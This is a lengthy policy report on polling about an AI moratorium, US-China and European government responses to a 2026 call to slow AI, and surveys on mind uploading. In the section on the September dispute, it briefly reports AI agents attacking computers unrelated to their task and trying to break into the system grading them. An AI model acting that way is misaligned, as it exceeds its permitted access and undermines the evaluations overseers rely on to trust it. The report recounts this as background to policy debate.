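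ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives a higher figure, 73%, for "halting the quick development of superintelligence". The phrase is hard to interpret because someone could agree with it if they wanted development stopped or only slowed.

A year earlier, Public First (2024) tested a range of AI policies on British adults. Banning new research into AI was the only policy that more people called a bad idea than a good one. In the same survey, just 21% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% hadn't known that leading laboratories were trying to. These answers are consistent with YouGov's if Britons object to superintelligence but not to AI research in general. The draft treaty, however, would also restrict a good deal of research.

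The evidence for continental Europe is much weaker. In 2026 the pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Hungary. The online magazine Social Europe summarizes the results as a demand for "rules, not bans". It supports this mainly with figures on how people use AI and whether they think it is harmful. It also argues that a total ban would be bad politics, which is a judgement about elections. Neither the figures nor the argument can show how many French or German people would accept a pause.

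Mandate found that many continental Europeans have not made up their minds about AI. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral or "don't know" answer about its merits. Americans have firmer views, yet their answers shifted by 42 points when a pollster changed the alternative offered. The result of a first French or German poll on a moratorium might therefore depend heavily on how its sponsor chose to word the question. Asking the question in several ways would make such a poll more useful.

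### The Chinese pause surveys

The first Chinese survey on an AI pause began within days of the 2023 open letter. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports answers from 566 people who completed an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April. The centre, based in Beijing, ran the survey with researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

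Among respondents, 27.39% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models for six months, for a total of about 33%. Slightly fewer, 30.57%, opposed a pause, and 29.51% said it would not be effective.

That last option makes the survey hard to compare with American ones. Someone who thinks a pause would fail may still wish it could work. If the researchers had offered only support and opposition, these people would have had to choose one, and total support could have been anywhere from 33% to 63%. The top of that range is slightly above what YouGov found in the United States that spring. Some of those who rejected the pause wrote that truly stopping was impossible, and one commenter described the call for a pause as "just a show".

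By contrast, 90.81% of respondents, including 82.66% of those who opposed the pause, wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large AI model used in social services. The question concerned how organizations use AI models, not whether companies may train more powerful ones, so respondents didn't have to choose between the framework and continued progress. Even so, the pattern resembles the one the AI Policy Institute found three years later among American voters, where people who opposed stopping AI also supported regulating it.

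The 566 respondents were not typical of Chinese adults. They had chosen to answer a questionnaire about a technical controversy, 92% had already heard of "giant AI models", and many worked in AI or computer science. Nearly 46% of those who worked on large models opposed the pause, as might be expected given that their jobs were at stake. Respondents from psychology, healthcare and the humanities were more favourable. A sample with fewer AI workers might have shown more support, but nobody can properly correct for this without knowing how ordinary Chinese adults would have answered.

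In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, through online forums open only to current students. Of these students, 35.16% supported pausing large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months, 43.29% disagreed, and about 21% were neutral or unsure. Yet 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. The students' views may have disproportionate influence because many graduates of the two universities go on to influential positions, but they don't represent those of China's population as a whole.

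The students' opposition to a pause fits their other answers. Four-fifths thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% agreed it could threaten humanity's existence. They also ranked misaligned AI last among likely causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans ranked the causes similarly in a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, but most supported a pause, so the ranking can't explain the difference between the two countries.

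Corvino and Li warn that the students may not have answered freely. The survey was anonymous, but participants gave their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment, and people in an authoritarian country may fear that officials will learn their answers. They worry most about the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority gave the answer the Chinese government prefers. They also point out that Americans support regulation at similar rates, so the answers may have been sincere.

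Fear probably distorted the pause question less. The students divided fairly evenly on it, which would be odd if most of them had been trying to give one safe answer. They also ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as the most concerning risk of AI, which was not a cautious choice in a country whose government has invested heavily in cameras and facial recognition. Still, a student who thought a pause would hurt China's development plans might have found it easier to say no than yes. The survey cannot show how many students answered no for this reason.

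Both surveys are now dated. In 2023 the letter's supporters were worried about systems more powerful than GPT-4, which companies have long since built. Newer surveys have included Chinese respondents but asked about other things. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment of December 2025 compared kinds of regulation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured support for six military uses of AI among 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. In every country, including China, people were least willing to accept AI that kills without human control. Chinese respondents evidently don't approve of every use of AI, but people can reject autonomous weapons without wanting to stop AI development.

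None of the pollsters discussed so far asked people in India, Japan, South Korea, Russia or the Gulf states about a pause, though others may have. General surveys of hope and worry about AI can't fill this gap. South Koreans, for example, are unusually relaxed about AI but might still accept a halt if their government and allies joined it.

### Would people stop if other countries did too?

Under a moratorium, each country stops on the condition that the others stop. Most pause polls leave this condition out. In response to the British result, BGR objected that a ban in Britain would be futile if the rest of the world built smarter-than-human AI anyway. Some Britons who did not support the ban may have thought the same, and they might support a global one. Other Britons may have supported the ban only because they assumed it would apply everywhere.

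Corvino and Li did specify a worldwide pause, and more students still opposed it than supported it. A worldwide pause would not, in principle, put China at a disadvantage, so confidence in AI's benefits is a likelier main reason for their opposition than fear of falling behind. Most students (60.7%) also rejected the claim that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, so many of them evidently wanted the two countries to work together on something other than a pause.

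*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closer to the terms of a treaty. It asked people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. It then averaged these ratings with those for a ban on smarter-than-human AI and a global ban on developing sentient AI. The combined score measures general support for bans and can't show whether people would support a halt regardless of what China did or only if China stopped too.

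In June 2026, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say it was extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30.

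Mentioning China somewhat increases support for developing AI quickly, though less than one might expect. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. About as many people chose the fast option in the Harris poll, which gave breakthroughs instead of China as the reason to hurry. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger effect in an older survey that asked people about speed twice. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted policies to let Americans develop it as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%.

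Americans have supported some reciprocal limits on military AI. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 59% favoured an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20% did not. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a bipartisan majority for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons are easy to picture, and voters would not lose anything they use if they were banned. Under a treaty on general AI development, voters would have to give up more. In 2026, the AI Policy Institute polled a much milder proposal, coordinating standards with allies, and found 55% in favour and 26% against, compared with 71% and 13% for mandatory safety tests before release.

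Fear of AI might make people less willing to give it up. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but across the nine countries they studied, such people were somewhat more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents saw military AI as a strategic necessity. A dangerous technology can seem even more dangerous when only a rival has it. Campaigners who stress the power of superintelligence could therefore increase support for an AI race among people who doubt that the other side would stop.

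In the America's New Majority Project survey, 74% of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI development, including 66% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI and 12% think the United States is, so some would see a halt as keeping their country in second place. MIRI's draft treaty includes inspections of computer chips to address the lack of trust. A useful poll would describe those inspections and ask people whether they would accept a halt if China submitted to them, and whether they would still accept it if China refused.

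## What have governments said about slowing AI?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government supports slowing AI development, and a moratorium could not work without them. In September 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies called for a slowdown. Within two days, President Donald Trump rejected the idea and a Chinese spokesperson criticized it. The two governments have since agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but have not announced any limit on what companies may build.

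### Which governments would a moratorium need?

Some governments could defeat an AI moratorium by refusing to join. The United States and China are the clearest cases, because a halt in either country would achieve little if the other's companies carried on.

Several smaller countries matter to an AI pause because they control parts of the AI chip supply. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints their circuits with machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most precise kind. South Korean companies produce most of the high-speed memory these chips need, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools. If all these governments joined a pause, a country that stayed out would find it hard to add computing power or replace old chips.

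| Governments | Why they matter | What a refusal would do |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Their companies build most of the leading AI systems | Defeat the moratorium within months |
| Taiwan | Its factories make most advanced AI chips | Let a country outside the agreement keep buying them |
| Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Their companies supply chipmaking machines, memory and materials | Help such a country make its own chips, over several years |
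| Britain, France, Germany, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | They have large data centres or could build them | Little at first, but more as algorithms improve |

The Dutch, South Korean and Japanese governments would probably follow the United States, which has already persuaded the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China. Taiwan is more awkward because the Chinese government claims the island as its own territory and objects to treaties that treat it as a state. An agreement might therefore have to bind Taiwan's factories without Taiwan signing it.

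Governments could ignore most of the countries in the last row when planning a six-month pause, but not when planning one long enough to develop emulation. Russia has far less computing power than the United States or China, but it could build more over twenty years, and other countries would find it hard to coerce a state with nuclear weapons.

### The September dispute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started the dispute on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the system that graded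 them.

The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

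Pacing is much milder than a moratorium. Amodei writes that it does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, whereas emulation would need at least twenty years. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". People who want a halt therefore can't count the leaders of the AI industry as allies, although both groups talk about slowing down.

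*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and that Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had already signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development.

Trump responded on 13 September, telling reporters that the United States leads China in AI, that he wants to keep it that way and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. The next day he wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

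A moratorium could in principle address Trump's worry about China, because inspectors would check that both countries had stopped. His belief that the dangers are not real is harder to address, because a president who does not expect a catastrophe has little reason to give up a lead, however good the inspections are.

Unlike Trump, most Americans, including a small majority of Republicans, think AI is developing too fast. He is closer to the public on international rules, since Americans showed no clear preference for them in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

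China responded on 14 September. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Guo called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development" of AI.

Forlini reported this as a rejection of the slowdown, which is reasonable because Guo was responding to the company leaders and spoke only of promoting development. But the remarks Xinhua quotes do not mention a slowdown, and "confrontation" sounds at least as much like a complaint about American policy toward China.

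Chinese officials still acknowledged that AI has risks. That same weekend the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay on six principal risks of AI. One was a threat to the security of the country's political regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. An official with that worry might want tight state control over who uses AI and for what, but not necessarily a halt, especially if a foreign rival might not stop.

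### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi and Trump began their summit on 24 September. It lasted three days and produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the two governments agreed to make the dialogue permanent and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

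The American and Chinese governments use different names for their dialogue in their official announcements. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and reported that both leaders had agreed to use that name for the technology. The Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue" in its own text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside the American one. The difference may be only a matter of preference, but it would complicate a treaty. If negotiators used "superintelligence" as the White House does, a ban on it would cover ordinary chatbots, so they would have to write their own definition.

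The incident channel between the US and China has no clear purpose yet. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That precedent could suggest either that further agreements will follow quickly or that they will take years. The American and Soviet governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and on a ban on most nuclear tests within two months, but they took another nine years to agree to limit their long-range missiles.

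The White House quickly limited expectations for dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". A moratorium with international inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

The US and Chinese governments planned their next exchange for November. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release.

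Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention a session of the dialogue, and neither government seems to have announced a separate one by early December. The dialogue has met at least once, in September, but it's unclear whether officials held the November exchange they had promised.

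Reports of the Shenzhen meeting conflict. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish basic safety limits. Xinhua's account does not mention such an agreement, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used his visit to oppose global rules that could constrain AI. Relying on the guardrails would be unwise until one of the governments publishes them.

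*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting also took place during a dispute over new American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Ng expected the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

A moratorium would require much more than these talks have attempted. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would require foreign inspectors in data centres. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Forlini before the September summit that the two countries had no basic agreement on which models to test, how to test them, or what role governments should play. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, gave a more general reason for doubt in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026): both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but they also value AI as a means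 of competing with each other.

### Does the Chinese government reject every pause?

Guo's statement fits two explanations. Chinese leaders may oppose any pause because they want the growth and power that AI could bring, or they may oppose only a pause designed to keep the United States ahead and might consider a fairer one.

Amodei's proposal gave Chinese leaders good reason to suspect a trick. In his essay, he promised developers more time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he opposes selling advanced chips to China. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead". Even a Chinese leader who feared superintelligence might have refused those terms.

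MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) provides further evidence of official concern, in statements by Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI campaigns for a halt and chose statements that suggest China would cooperate, so the collection is not a balanced sample. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against reckless competition between countries. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to ensure that humans could "press the stop button at critical moments".

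Zhang's remark comes closest to supporting a pause, but it concerns the ability to stop a dangerous system rather than an agreement not to build one. No official in the collection calls for a halt to AI development. MIRI would surely have included such a call if it had found one, so its absence is fairly good evidence that no senior official had publicly made one by July 2026.

The strongest warnings come from scientists. Yi Zeng, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and said in April 2026 that there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Andrew Yao, another of the institute's leaders, has warned of existential risks from AI. Their roles at the institute might help them persuade officials, but they don't speak for the government.

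Official Chinese speeches give development at least as much weight as safety. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, Sun (2026), who coordinates AI policy at the foreign ministry, compares them to the two wings of a bird. He says China aims to enter a new stage of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. He also warns against letting a few countries and companies monopolize AI, and he might see that danger in a treaty that froze the current order.

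However, a halt might do less damage to this plan than it seems, because much of the "AI Plus" programme that Sun described involves using AI in industry, science and public services. This could continue with existing models under MIRI's draft treaty. Chinese leaders would find it harder to accept a permanent American lead in military uses of AI, or export controls that remained after both countries had stopped.

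There is therefore some evidence that Chinese officials were objecting in September to an American advantage, but much less that they would accept an equal pause. They also risk little by calling for global rules while the American government refuses to discuss them. The United States could test their sincerity by offering to stop at the same time, accept inspections and relax the chip restrictions, but the Trump administration has shown no interest in doing so.

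Chinese officials regularly call for a global framework for AI under the United Nations, whereas Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national rules.

### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September, days after Xi's visit, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies. Amodei notes in his second essay that the accord recommends steps similar to embedding outside evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

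The accord suggests that Trump is more willing to accept guardrails than his social media posts imply. But auditing how a company builds AI is far weaker than making it stop. The accord also falls short of the mandatory safety tests that most voters favoured in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The gap between the government and the public is probably clearer on these tests than on a pause.

The Sanders and Casar bill would go much further. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and outlaw systems with certain traits that its sponsors see as warning signs. In November Casar called a narrower bill, which would ban only recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

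In his second essay, Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A sponsor of the superintelligence ban also wants the law to restrict this process, although the two disagree about a pause. Such a limit could slow AI considerably without stopping it, and might be the strictest measure Congress would pass.

When Garekar (2026) wrote *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Congress was divided and inactive on AI, and significant legislation seemed unlikely before a major incident. Democrats have since won control of both houses, starting in January 2027. To pass a law slowing AI, they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. An American law could stop only work under American jurisdiction, so it would not be a moratorium unless the Chinese government acted too.

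### Europe, the United Nations and other governments

Nearly every government in the table has signed the Bletchley Declaration, which about thirty countries agreed on at a British summit in November 2023. It calls for safe AI and international cooperation on AI's risks, but it doesn't commit the signatories to slowing down. They included the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Russia or Taiwan.

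European leaders have recently focused more on catching up. At a meeting in Dublin in November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen described plans for seven large computing centres at a cost of about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). MIRI's draft treaty would subject centres of that size to inspection, and a halt would remove one reason to build them. The focus on competitiveness fits poorly with the German public's preference for safety over innovation.

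On 9 November, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Governments seem to find sharing warnings the easiest measure to accept, since Trump and Xi had agreed to something similar in September.

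Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Chinese government has long wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. The American government has asked even the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports, so it is unlikely to accept anything close to this framework. Guterres did not ask for a moratorium, but one would need many of the same institutions as oversight.

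In July 2026, Russia and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The other founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. The ministry says the organization is meant to promote both the development and the governance of AI, and Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places when it launched. Membership is therefore poor evidence that the Russian government would accept a halt. But if Chinese leaders ever decided to support one, they could use the organization to bring Russia and many smaller countries into the discussion.

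Any prediction of how the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea would respond to a proposed halt is largely guesswork. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are spending heavily on data centres and stand to lose money, but they depend on American chips, so the US government could put great pressure on them. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence and would probably find it hard to stay out of an agreement signed by the US and China. India would be freer to refuse.

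## What do people think of mind uploading, and where have they been asked?

Americans are divided over mind uploading and lean slightly against developing it. Researchers in Finland have studied why some people approve of it and others don't, and a team based mostly in Britain has asked small groups whether they would upload themselves. There seem to be no surveys on uploading from China, India, Japan or Russia, so nobody can yet say which countries would accept it most readily.

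### Do Americans want the technology developed?

The best national figure comes from an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, asked how strongly people supported or opposed "developing technology for uploading human minds to a computer system". On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), the average answer was 1.72, which is slightly below the midpoint of 2, but by too much to be explained by sampling error alone. The answers were spread almost as widely as if equal numbers had chosen each of the five options, so many Americans must feel strongly one way or the other.

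This doesn't seem to be a dislike of far-fetched technology in general. The same people gave an average of 2.28 to making other planets habitable for humans. On average, they rated the two technologies as about equally likely to happen, and both as more likely than not. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that neuroscientists are split on a related question, whether anyone will ever be able to extract memories from a preserved brain or upload them to a computer.

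Support for uploading was higher among men, younger people, people who watched more science fiction and people who followed science news. The survey company, Qualtrics, used quotas to match the sample to the population by age, sex, race, education, income and region. But all respondents came from online panels, whose members may be more comfortable with computers than other Americans. If so, the true national average is lower than 1.72.

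Brewer and Cuddy asked about developing mind uploading technology, which is closer to a decision a government would make than any other question in this small field. They did not say who would pay for it, whose minds would be uploaded, or what the uploaded people would do in the computer.

### The scientist who uploads himself

Most of the other research relies on a single short story. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018), participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines travel to his brain, replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one's function to a computer. When they finish, his body drops to the floor, and he then wakes up inside the computer.

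Participants rated the scientist's behaviour from 1 to 7 on nine or ten items, such as whether he had acted irresponsibly and whether the law should forbid what he did. The researchers averaged the answers into one approval score and looked for traits that correlated with it. The four samples totalled 952 people. The first was 268 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The second and third were visitors to a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki, and the fourth was members of Finnish student associations who answered online.

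The table shows the change in approval, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with a one-point rise in each trait, holding the other traits in that analysis constant. The analyses differed slightly between samples. A dash means the trait was not in the analysis.

| Sample | Concern for purity | Interest in science fiction | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online | −0.25 | +0.10 | – |
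| 160 Finnish library visitors | −0.27 | +0.24 | – |
| 221 Finnish library visitors | −0.27 | +0.29 | −0.20 |
| 303 Finnish students online | −0.14 | +0.21 | −0.17 |

People score high on "purity", a moral outlook, if they think, for example, that chastity is an important virtue or that an act's decency matters a lot in judging whether it is right. Approval of the scientist was 0.25 points lower for each additional point of purity, so someone with the highest possible purity score would approve about 1.5 points less than someone with the lowest. That is a substantial difference on a seven-point scale, and it was similar in the American sample and both library samples.

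Sexual disgust is how disgusted people feel at things like overhearing strangers having sex. Its link with uploading is odd. Laakasuo and colleagues speculate that people who dislike seeing a person treated as an object may see uploading as doing that to a mind. Disgust at germs and dirt made no difference. On average, participants did not find the story very disgusting, rating it below 3 out of 7 in both the American sample and the second library sample.

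Older people approved less. In the American sample and both library samples, people 40 years older scored roughly 0.8 points lower, although this gap mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for moral values and the other traits. Emulation is decades away, so it matters whether today's young people will keep their views as they age, which can't be determined from a single survey.

Laakasuo and colleagues also varied the story. In the first library sample, the scientist moved his mind to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and approval did not differ detectably between versions. They concluded that people object to the transfer itself, not the destination. But only about 40 people read each version, too few to reveal a modest difference. In the second library sample, the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule. Some participants read that his heart kept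 beating afterwards and others that it stopped, which also made no detectable difference.

The evidence on fear of death is weaker than later papers imply. In the second library sample, people who feared death more approved of uploading more, by 0.15 points per point of anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers added disgust to the analysis. They also reported that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, and concluded that people see uploading as a way to extend life and not as dying. But all four statements on the suicide scale favour a right to suicide, and the article describes high scores as approval. If that description is correct, people who accept suicide were the ones more accepting of uploading. Either the description or the interpretation must be wrong, so the finding is unreliable.

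### Does religion matter more in America than in Finland?

Religious Americans in the 2018 study approved of uploading less than other Americans did. Laakasuo and colleagues reported that the effect did not appear in Finland, which they found unsurprising because the United States is one of the most religious Western countries and Finland one of the most secular. This is the only direct comparison between countries in the research on uploading.

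Without moral values in the analysis, each extra point of religiosity went with 0.18 points less approval in both the United States and Finland. Adding moral values reduced the American figure to about 0.10, which was still significant, and the Finnish one to almost nothing. Concern for purity and respect for authority seemed to account for the lower approval among religious Finns.

Even the remaining difference may not be real, because the Finnish estimate comes from only 160 people. Its margin of error runs from 0.18 points less approval to 0.16 points more for each point of religiosity, which easily includes the American result. The samples also differed in more than nationality, since the Americans were doing paid tasks online and the Finns were visiting a library. The study is good evidence that religious people in two Western countries are somewhat warier of uploading, but it can't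 reliably show whether religion's effect differs between them.

Brewer and Cuddy also measured political ideology and the importance of religion. Neither correlated consistently with answers to the survey's four questions about uploading and terraforming, but either could still be linked to support for uploading in particular.

### One sample, two papers

Two later papers use the same sample of 1,007 people, so they are not independent confirmations. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, studied antisocial personality traits. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, used the participants' answers about death and the meaning of life. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from the earlier study, and the average age and share of men match exactly.

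The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The study included only native English speakers and did not analyse the results by country, so the results can't represent American or British opinion. About two-thirds of the participants were atheists or agnostics.

Everyone read the story of the scientist. People who believed that nothing of the mind survives death gave him an average rating of 4.58 out of 7. Those who were unsure gave him 4.21, and those who believed in some kind of afterlife gave him 3.91. Weighted by group size, the overall average is about 4.2, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4.

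The believers' score was so close to the midpoint that they may have been neutral on average. But only a quarter of the sample called themselves monotheists, and the believers also included people who expect reincarnation and people who think the mind survives death but have no idea what happens to it afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence about devout Christians, Muslims or Hindus, whose religions' teachings may lead them to different views.

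People who felt strongly that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less of uploading, with a correlation of −0.19. This held whether or not they believed in an afterlife. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues suggest that such people may expect to leave a legacy and so have less need of a technological afterlife. They add that people don't normally condemn something just because they don't need it. Few people without glasses, for example, disapprove of those who wear them. Believers may instead think that the scientist is playing God, or is killing himself. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the 2018 claim that people do not see uploading as a form of suicide.

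The 2021 paper examined a concern among some AI safety researchers that uploading would attract callous people who wanted power over others. Before collecting data, the team predicted that people with psychopathic traits would approve of uploading more. That link was weak and disappeared when they refined their analysis. They then tested Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative self-interest, and found a more consistent link. Because they switched to this trait after seeing the data, the finding still needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

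| Trait | Correlation with approval of the scientist |
|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 |
| Willingness to harm one person to save several | +0.26 |
| Machiavellianism | +0.18 |
| Psychopathy | +0.15 |
| Pathogen disgust | −0.08 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.18 means that Machiavellianism accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval, so many of the people who approved must have been decent. Participants judged whether a fictional scientist had behaved acceptably. They did not say whether they wanted to be uploaded themselves, so the study is weak evidence about who would volunteer. It is still reasonable to worry about who would volunteer, since the plan to pause AI for emulation depends on people whom others can trust.

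These participants viewed the scientist slightly more favourably than Brewer and Cuddy's respondents viewed the technology. The samples could explain this, since the American one was designed to resemble the population. But the questions also differ, and someone can think that a scientist has the right to experiment on himself and still oppose a programme to develop uploading for everyone.

### Would people upload themselves?

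The third kind of question is about uploading one's own mind. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports two small surveys that asked whether people would upload if their body were dying. In the first, in spring 2020, just over a quarter of 82 people said they would, and almost twice as many said they would not. The dataset's record, *Mind uploading* (Thornton, 2021), describes its coverage as "Mainly UK".

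In the second survey, 128 people went through a website between February 2023 and February 2024 that told the stories of two uploaded characters. One was from the television comedy *Upload*, in which the rich buy a pleasant digital afterlife, and the other was from the much bleaker video game *Soma*. This time 38% were willing to upload their minds.

Thornton and colleagues treat the 12-point gap in willingness as part of a significant rise in favourable views, but that conclusion is shaky. With samples this small, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in fifteen. The second group also came from Prolific, which recruits internationally, so the comparison does not track British opinion from 2020 to 2024. Watching the story clips may also have changed people's minds, as Thornton and colleagues acknowledge, and they had no control group that answered without watching them.

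Most respondents wanted a physical body after being uploaded, and living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. Most were troubled by no longer being strictly human, though a majority still expected the new existence to be worth living. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. A fixed extension of life was preferred by 41%, while over a third preferred to live forever and just under a quarter wanted neither.

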